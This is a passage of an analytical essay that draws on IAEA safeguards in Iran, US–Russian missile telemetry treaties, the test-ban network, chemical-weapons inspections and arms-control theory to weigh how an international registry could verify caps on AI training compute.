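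Confidential information can still leak despite these rules. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report the same day the agency sent it to member states. The agency's inspectors may keep secrets well, but a registry should expect anything it sends to dozens of governments to reach the press.

The monitoring was fairly cheap. The IAEA (2025) estimated in September that verifying the deal and applying the protocol in Iran cost €10.4 million a year. Contributions from outside its regular budget were to cover €4.6 million of this, but the agency had pledges for the work under the deal only until the end of January 2026.

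### What happened when access ended

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later began to exceed its limits. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring. Cameras kept recording for a time, but Iran kept the recordings, and the IAEA could only hope to see them later. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi warned that the agency's confidence in its continuity of knowledge was falling, according to Crisis Group. The Jerusalem Post reported that in November 2021 he told the Board that inspectors still had no access to a workshop at Karaj, which prevented the IAEA from restoring surveillance across the sites covered by the deal.

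In June 2022, after the Board criticised it for insufficient cooperation, Iran removed 27 cameras and the online enrichment monitor at Natanz. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants under the older safeguards agreement and measure the uranium there, but they had lost the record of how many centrifuges Iran was making. Centrifuge production resembles computation in that inspectors who missed it cannot reconstruct it by measuring what remains at the declared sites.

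The next, much more serious break began when Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to its Board, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The agency had verified nearly all of it before the attacks but could no longer say how much was left or where it was.

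Iran's declaration of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025 was of little use without a visit. Inspectors planned to go there the next day, but the bombing began first. In November 2026, Reuters reported that the IAEA still didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

Who caused the break is disputed. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reports the Iranian ambassador's argument that holding Iran responsible amounts to blaming the victim. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety in June 2025 and stopped work again after further American and Israeli attacks in February 2026. But Iran also passed a law suspending cooperation, and in November 2025 it ended an agreement that would have restarted inspections. The IAEA's June report lists ten facilities,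 besides the three units of the Bushehr power plant, that the 2025 strikes did not affect. Inspectors had no access to those ten during the reporting period either, and Iran responds that the threat of attack continues.

By 19 November 2026, little had changed. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at Bushehr. Western governments said that the IAEA had lacked continuity of knowledge about the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* quotes the agency's proposal for "incremental steps" to let inspectors return.

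A registry could lose its telemetry in the same way. An operator or its government can disconnect the feed within hours, and may have a reason that outsiders find hard to dismiss, such as a cyberattack on the monitoring software. The registry would know immediately that the readings had stopped, but not what the chips did afterwards.

### From an anomaly to the Security Council

When the IAEA finds an anomaly, it usually writes to the state first. In early 2026, its analysts noticed regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of a tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency wrote to Iran on 6 February to ask for a visit. Iran replied the same day, saying the site had been the target of illegal attacks, and inspectors didn't get in.

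If letters and inspections don't settle a question, the Director General reports to the 35-country Board of Governors. If the Board finds the state in non-compliance, the IAEA's statute requires it to inform all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, stresses the difference between the staff's technical assessment and the Board's decision, which can be political. She also points out that non-compliance has no agreed definition and doesn't prove that a state has a weapons programme.

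The case of the uranium traces in Iran shows how long the whole process can take:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| From 2019 | Iran fails to cooperate fully with the IAEA's questions about undeclared material and activities |
| 31 May 2025 | The Director General sends the Board a full assessment |
| 12 June 2025 | The Board finds Iran in non-compliance but puts off telling the Security Council |
| September 2025 to June 2026 | The Board puts it off at four more meetings |
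| 9 September 2026 | The Board reports Iran to the Security Council |

The Board thus took almost 15 months to pass on its own finding. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, says that the delays gave Iran time to change course but that Iran's cooperation did not improve. These four governments sponsored the resolution, so they had a strong incentive to present the Board as patient.

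Murphy (2026) noted in September that the IAEA board had reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Twenty-three countries voted for the report, while China, Russia and Niger voted against. Tehran rejected its legal basis, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). New sanctions are unlikely because China and Russia can veto them.

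The procedure for restoring sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked quickly. A complaint from one party would restore earlier UN resolutions after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore veto continued sanctions relief, but not the return of sanctions. Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that France, Germany and the United Kingdom used this procedure and that the resolutions returned on 28 September 2025. Iran, China and Russia dispute that this was lawful.

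A formal finding can also have unintended effects. Israel began bombing Iran the day after the Board's vote in June 2025, and Alvira mentions reports that Israel used the resolution as a justification. A registry that announced a "violation" based on a power pattern might give a government an excuse to attack a data centre. It would be safer to publish exactly what each kind of finding means, and to keep "we have unanswered questions" separate from "the operator exceeded the cap".

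### Applying the procedure to a two-week run

On 200,000 GPUs, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 15 days. The registry might notice it on day 1, write to the operator on day 2 and receive an unconvincing answer on day 5. If inspectors could come at 24 hours' notice, they might arrive by day 7 and report on day 10. That would leave five days for the registry's board to meet, agree and persuade somebody to act before the run ended. The IAEA's Board normally meets every three months, though it can hold special sessions. The questions about Iran had been open for more than six years when the case reached the Security Council, and a process 100 times faster would still have taken about three weeks.

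Members could shorten this by agreeing on the consequences beforehand. A treaty might give operators 48 hours to answer a question and require them to pause the job if they miss the deadline. The registry couldn't enforce the pause, but it could easily check it through telemetry, because a drop in load across 200,000 chips is much easier to recognise than a job's purpose. If the load didn't fall, penalties could follow automatically unless members voted to stop them, as with the returning UN resolutions. These might include a halt to chip deliveries or a ban on selling access to the model.

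A two-day pause on this cluster would waste 9.6 million GPU-hours if the alarm were false, so the registry would need stronger evidence than a classifier's label before starting the pause. A government that wanted the model for its own use might accept the penalties and finish the run, so inspectors would have to approve large runs before they begin.

### Grossi's doubts about governing AI

Grossi, the head of the IAEA, is sceptical of AI governance, although supporters of an international AI body often cite his agency. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti published an interview with him in July 2026 under the headline *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* ("Grossi came out against global control over artificial intelligence"). RIA quotes him as saying that he is not a great supporter of what some call AI governance. He thinks algorithms are so complex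 that it is almost impossible to grasp what is happening in Russia, China and the United States, let alone put it all "in one bag" and pretend to govern it.

The headline goes somewhat further than the quotations, which don't mention a control body or the monitoring of chips. His objection is also weaker against a registry that only counts hardware, since counting doesn't require understanding any algorithms. The objection is stronger when the registry has to decide whether a busy cluster is training, and which work belongs to the same model.

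Grossi would prefer a practical approach with some common criteria. He wants to obtain certain minimum guarantees by working with leading AI companies as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. A registry could start this way, with a few companies and simple inventories. The IAEA's system also started small. Its first safeguards document, in 1961, covered only small research facilities and reactors with less than 100 megawatts of thermal output. The agency added larger reactors in 1964 and fuel plants later in the decade, and it had no standard agreement covering all of a country's peaceful nuclear material until 1971.

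## Arms control treaties: exchanged data and limited access

In nuclear safeguards an international agency checks states, but under the missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, the two rivals checked each other. For 15 years they did so partly with telemetry, which in missile testing means the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during flight, such as its acceleration, its temperature and the moments when its stages separate.

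### What START I made each side send

The SALT II treaty of 1979 was the first attempt to regulate missile telemetry. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) explains that the treaty banned deliberately withholding telemetry if this would impede verification, but never specified which data verification needed. The country testing the missile therefore decided what to encrypt. A compute treaty that asked operators for "relevant telemetry" would likewise let them decide what to withhold.

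START I, signed in July 1991 and in effect from December 1994, was much more precise. Each side had to broadcast all the measurements it made during test flights of its long-range missiles. It could not encrypt or jam the signal, send it in a narrow beam, or store the data in a capsule instead of broadcasting it. The treaty allowed exceptions for up to eleven flights a year, but neither side could use them to encrypt data on how the missile's stages worked.

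The testing side then had to hand over tapes of the broadcast. *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, an official American commentary, gives the deadline as 50 days after the flight. The amended text in the US State Department's *Telemetry Protocol* (2002) allows 65. So that the recipient could interpret the data, the testing side also had to explain how it had encoded them and where on the tape each measurement was. It had to demonstrate the playback equipment and let the other side buy it. If a tape was incomplete or unreadable, the recipient had 45 days to complain, and the sender had 30 days to explain or send a better copy.

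The testing side still chose what to measure, so it could leave out a sensor. The protocol therefore required a profile of the missile's acceleration after every flight. If the testing side had not measured the acceleration, its engineers had to estimate it.

Acceleration mattered because *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)* (1991) capped the total throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles at 3,600 tonnes. Throw-weight is roughly the weight that a missile can send towards its targets, including the warheads and the device that releases them. Analysts can work it out from a simple formula:

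mass = thrust / acceleration

Suppose that a missile's last stage pushes with 100,000 newtons and accelerates at 40 metres per second squared just before its fuel runs out. The stage and its load then weigh 2,500 kg. If the empty stage weighs 700 kg, the load weighs 1,800 kg. When the releasing device later lets go of a 200 kg dummy warhead, the same thrust has only 1,600 kg to push, so the acceleration jumps by an eighth. By counting such releases, the other side could tell how many warheads the missile could carry, which START I also limited. (The numbers here are invented.)

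A compute registry would also have to infer something that no sensor measures directly. But the missile analysts had better evidence, because Newton's second law relates acceleration to mass regardless of what the missile's owner intends. The relationship between a GPU's power draw and the purpose of its work is much looser, and an operator can change it with software.

The recipient could also check whether a tape was genuine when it arrived weeks later, by comparing it with what its own receivers on land and at sea had recorded. GPU readings travel over cables inside the operator's building, so a rival can't record a second copy. A hash would reveal later edits to the readings, but not readings that were false from the start.

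START I also restricted publication of the missile data that the United States and Russia exchanged. Under an annex on the US State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information* page, the receiving side could not publish the tapes or the explanations unless both sides agreed.

### How New START narrowed the exchange

In the talks on a successor to START I, which expired in December 2009, Russia strongly resisted another general exchange of telemetry. According to the Congressional Research Service, Russia argued that the exchange was unfair because it was developing new missiles while the United States only tested old ones occasionally. Although the rule was the same for both countries, Russia would have disclosed more. The country building clusters fastest would likely make the same complaint about a compute registry.

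Under a compromise in New START, which took effect in February 2011, the two sides would exchange telemetry on an equal number of launches, up to five a year. Each side would choose which of its own launches to share and could encrypt the data from the rest. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* (2012) set the number for the first year at one launch each.

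If an operator could choose which five training runs a year to show the registry, it would choose legal ones, so an exchange on these terms would be almost useless for enforcing a cap. New START's telemetry exchange was meant to promote openness. *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010), from the US Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, states that telemetry was not needed to verify the treaty, because the treaty had dropped the limit on throw-weight and didn't restrict new types of missile.

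The change shows how much the data needed for verification depends on what a treaty limits. Once the negotiators stopped limiting what a missile could lift, they could mostly do without its flight data and rely on serial numbers, inspections and satellites. A registry could similarly do without most utilisation data if the treaty limited only the number of chips in a cluster. If negotiators find telemetry too sensitive, they may therefore make more progress by changing the limit than by arguing about the sensors.

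### The end of New START

WSOC-TV's *Russia and US discussed nuclear arms and agreed talks need to start*, an Associated Press report from February 2026, describes how verification under the treaty ended. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying Russia couldn't admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia still promised to respect the limits on warheads and missiles.

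Telemetry exchanges also stopped after Russia suspended New START. The US State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) accuses Russia of violating its duties to send notifications, data updates and telemetry, since the United States considered the suspension legally invalid. Both sides could still observe silos and submarines by satellite. A compute registry that lost its telemetry would be worse off, because satellites can show a data centre but not what its chips are doing.

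New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in more than half a century. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump wanted a better treaty that included China, and China refused. Six months later, Russia saw no point in making further proposals, according to a source quoted in Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How America's 'better' became the enemy of the good").

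The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised dialogue on nuclear risks, with no timetable and no plan for arms control talks. If these governments can't agree to count missiles after half a century of practice, it is hard to be optimistic about GPUs. But China objects because its nuclear arsenal is much smaller than the other two, and it may not have the same objection for a technology in which it is a close competitor.

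### The test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It isn't in force because several of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so, including the United States and China. But its monitoring network has been running for years.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations around the world, most of which already operate. They record ground vibrations, sound waves in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles or gases. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, and every member state can get the raw data and the centre's analysis. The centre's staff locate and describe each event, but governments decide what it was and whether it broke the treaty. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006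 and 2017.

The stations follow common technical standards, but the host countries own and operate them. In August 2019, after an explosion at a Russian missile test site released radiation, several Russian stations that measure radioactivity stopped sending data. Russian officials said that sending data was voluntary. Stations in other countries could still look for the radiation because wind can carry radioactive material across borders.

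| System | Who takes the readings | Independent check | Who receives the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I telemetry | The country testing the missile | The other side records the broadcast | The other side only |
| New START telemetry | The country testing the missile, which also chooses the launches | The other side can record unencrypted broadcasts | The other side only |
| Test-ban network | Host countries, with stations built to a common standard | Stations in other countries record the same event | All member states |
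| GPU telemetry | The operator's own machines | Electricity, cooling and network readings, if the registry can trust them | Whoever the treaty allows |

A compute registry would be closer to START I than to the test-ban network, because its data would come from the party under inspection. But it would lack the independent recording that made missile telemetry believable. Training a model produces no seismic signal that other countries can detect, and outside observers can learn little about the work inside a building from signs such as heat and power demand.

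Negotiators could bring the registry closer to the test-ban model by having it own the electricity meters and network taps. That would improve the evidence, but copying the test ban's rule of sharing data with every member would be a mistake. Sharing a seismic record of an earthquake does little harm, whereas raw GPU telemetry would reveal members' training runs and spare capacity to their rivals. It would probably be better to combine shared instruments with START I's restrictions on who sees the results.

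### Counting neutrons through a canister

Even inspectors standing next to a weapon may need to learn only one thing about it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the longer-range SS-25. Their first stages looked alike and both missiles sat in closed canisters, so an SS-20 could have passed for an SS-25.

The two sides agreed to tell SS-20 and SS-25 missiles apart by counting neutrons. As Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* explains, inspectors used radiation detectors to measure each missile's neutron signature. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so the radiation outside the canister differed in strength and pattern. Inspectors compared their readings with reference measurements from missiles of each type. They never had to open the canister, and a neutron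 count reveals far less about a warhead's design than a detailed gamma-ray spectrum would.

A registry could try something similar by having the power probe described earlier report only whether the current shows the brief dip of a weight update. But the INF inspectors had to distinguish between two known missiles, and the Soviet Union couldn't easily change how many neutrons a warhead emits. Cluster operators, by contrast, run thousands of different programs and can rewrite any of them overnight.

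### Managed access in chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers an industry with many legitimate secrets. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The inspected state can't refuse, but it can use managed access to limit what the inspectors see.

The convention lets the host do this by removing papers from offices, covering equipment, logging off computers and restricting chemical analysis to checking for banned substances and their remains. The host may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern another way.

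Most of these measures would work in a data centre. Staff could cover the screens and labels while inspectors counted the racks. However, random selection can easily miss undeclared chips kept in a single hall. If a site has 40 halls and inspectors may enter ten chosen at random, they have a 25% chance of finding the one that holds undeclared chips. If five halls hold them, the chance of finding at least one of those halls rises to 78%.

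The timing is less suitable. A state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspection team lands, and may then take up to 108 hours to let the team into the site. In those five days, the example cluster of 200,000 GPUs could complete a third of a 10^26 FLOP run, or finish a smaller run whose files the operator could then delete. A chemical weapons plant is much harder to hide in five days because chemicals soak into concrete.

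No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, even though governments repeatedly accused each other of violations. Routine inspections of declared sites have been common, but nobody knows how well managed access would work if a host had something serious to hide.

### Information barriers

An information barrier goes further than covering equipment. Inspectors bring a detector close to a warhead, and a small computer inside a sealed box compares the measurements with values that both sides have agreed on, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, then turns on a green or red light. The inspectors see the light but not the measurements, which the box deletes.

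The host worries that the box will secretly store or transmit the design of its warhead, and the inspectors worry that the host has built a box that always shows a green light. If the inspectors supply the box, the host may insist on keeping it after it has measured a warhead, and then the inspectors can't take it apart to check that it worked correctly. One solution is to build several identical boxes and let the inspectors choose some to use and others to take home.

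Governments have built and demonstrated such systems. In 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos measured a real weapon component behind an information barrier while Russian visitors watched. Russian engineers later built another system in a joint project with the United States and the IAEA, and demonstrated it on unclassified plutonium in 2009. Britain developed a simple barrier jointly with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons. No treaty in force has used an information barrier to confirm that an object is a warhead.

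A newer idea avoids recording the secret at all. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed sending a beam of neutrons through a warhead and counting how many come out at each point behind it. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count. If a genuine warhead would let 300 neutrons through to one detector and 450 to another, the host loads them with 700 and 550. After the test, both read about 1,000. Any warhead of the same type gives the same result, apart from random noise, while a fake makes some detectors read too high or too low. To stop the host from adjusting the starting counts to suit a fake, the inspectors choose at random which set of detectors goes with which warhead.

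Researchers demonstrated the principle in 2016 with metal cubes in place of warheads. The method works because two warheads of the same type should be identical, but two legal training runs can differ in almost every respect, so a registry has no standard to compare them with. An information barrier for compute would have to apply a general rule, such as "no weights changed" or "the total stayed below the cap", and its sealed computer would be much more complicated than one that compares neutron counts. The isolated room in Cankaya's design is essentially this kind of barrier.

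### Why arms control is rare

The effort that governments put into hiding things from inspectors has a general explanation. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman are political scientists who wanted to know why states spend so much on arms races when an agreement could give both sides similar security for less money. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put most of the blame on monitoring. The argument can be broken into steps:

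1. Arming is expensive, so two rivals could both gain by agreeing to arm less.
2. Each would gain even more by arming secretly while the other kept its promise. Neither will therefore sign without some way to check.
3. Monitoring that is good enough to reveal cheating also reveals other things, such as where weapons are and how to destroy them.
4. A rival can use that information in a war, or to make threats in a crisis. Past a certain point, a state is safer in an arms race than under inspection.
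5. An agreement is therefore possible only if the least monitoring that reassures one side is no more than the most that the other can safely accept. Often no such level exists.

"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to verify compliance can also threaten a state's security. It presents evidence from the arms races between the two world wars, the Cold War, and Iraq after the Gulf War. The Iraqi case suggests that even honest states can have something to fear from inspectors, because a government that expects an attack has good reasons to hide its defences whether or not it has banned weapons.

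The third and fourth steps of the argument are the weakest. Knowing more about a rival can also make a state feel safer, since governments that know little tend to assume the worst. The Congressional Research Service reports that START I inspectors learned useful things unrelated to the treaty's limits, and that the contact helped ease suspicions. Most analysts thought the same of missile telemetry. Coe and Vaynman could fairly reply that both sides kept submarines at sea that no inspector could find, so neither risked losing its ability to strike back by showing its silos. But then the argument depends heavily on what forces a state has left after it lets inspectors in.

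For compute, the risk of disclosure probably depends on the type of data. Disclosing the location of a huge data centre carries little risk, but disclosing the activity of a military cluster during a crisis could be very dangerous. Unlike a submarine, a data centre can't move after a rival learns where it is and how much work it does.

### The argument applied to AI training

An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American publication on defence and foreign policy, applies this argument to AI. It begins in early 1963, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban required on-site inspections, but every visit was also an opportunity to spy. The two sides gave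 up on banning underground tests and banned all others that year.

Each number of inspections, three or seven, reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept. No expert had calculated that three were too few or that seven were enough. A registry would face the same kind of question when it set its alarm threshold. If engineers calculated that a setting would miss one run in ten, only governments could decide whether that was acceptable.

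The article then considers a deal between the United States and China that is easier to reach than a cap. Each would declare in advance any training run above a certain size and allow monitoring of it, but could train whatever it liked. Even this deal makes sense only if neither side expects a small lead to turn into lasting dominance, because a country that expected to win the race outright would gain nothing by warning its rival.

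The article uses a comparison by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to judge how hard the monitoring would be. Missile silos are easy to verify because they are large, stay in one place and have no civilian use. Biotechnology is hard to verify because the same tank can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. An AI cluster falls somewhere between the two, because it is as visible as a silo but may do legal research, serve customers and work for the armed forces in the same week.

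The article's most original claim is that improving one part of verification can make another part worse. Suppose the registry's classifier produces too many false alarms, so operators agree to share data on traffic between chips. The false alarms fall, but a rival's analysts can now work out how a company divides a model among its chips. The company demands coarser data, which brings back some of the doubt about the classifier's results. Politicians who already opposed the treaty then use that doubt to call for more inspections. Better AI speeds this up, because the same software that detects forbidden training can find secrets in data that looked harmless when the operator handed it over. A rival can also store the data and analyse it again in five years with better tools.

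The history of test bans suggests that this cycle isn't inevitable. Seismology improved so much after 1963 that a worldwide network can now detect quite small underground explosions. Nobody had to give up more secrets, because the improvement came from instruments outside the suspected test site. Better satellite images or chip sales records would help in the same way for compute. The conflict described in the article is most likely to arise over better readings from inside the cluster.

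### Whether privacy-preserving measurement can help

Supporters of verification have a good reply to Coe and Vaynman. The fifth step assumes that more assurance always means more exposure. But inspectors used the neutron counts to identify the missile in the canister, with very little exposure for the Soviet Union. If hardware can sign a statement that a cluster stayed below its cap, and reveal nothing else, an agreement may become possible where none was before.

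The War on the Rocks article accepts part of this. It proposes a standard called "filterability": evidence of compliance must be separable from everything else, and the inspected party must be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to look away is not enough. But the article calls it conjecture that anyone could meet this standard for AI clusters against a hostile state.

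Two problems make that caution reasonable. First, even if a privacy-preserving device settled the argument over data, operators and inspectors would still have to trust its chips and software. The warhead projects never fully solved this problem, even for a box with two lights. Second, small disclosures add up. One signed message that a cluster is below its cap reveals almost nothing, but a year of daily messages might show how often a laboratory starts a new experiment, especially if a rival compares them with satellite images and job advertisements. A registry could reduce this risk by asking for one total per quarter, but it would then learn about a violation months late.

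Timing may also matter more than technology. In a book published in 2026, Vaynman argues that political change at home, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible because rivals become less sure what to expect. States that already had an informal understanding then tend to write it down with light monitoring, while states that expected to be deceived take a risk on an agreement with intensive verification. The United States and China have no informal understanding about training compute and are very suspicious of each other. If she is right, a first agreement between them would more likely include inspectors in the data centres than rely on telemetry alone.
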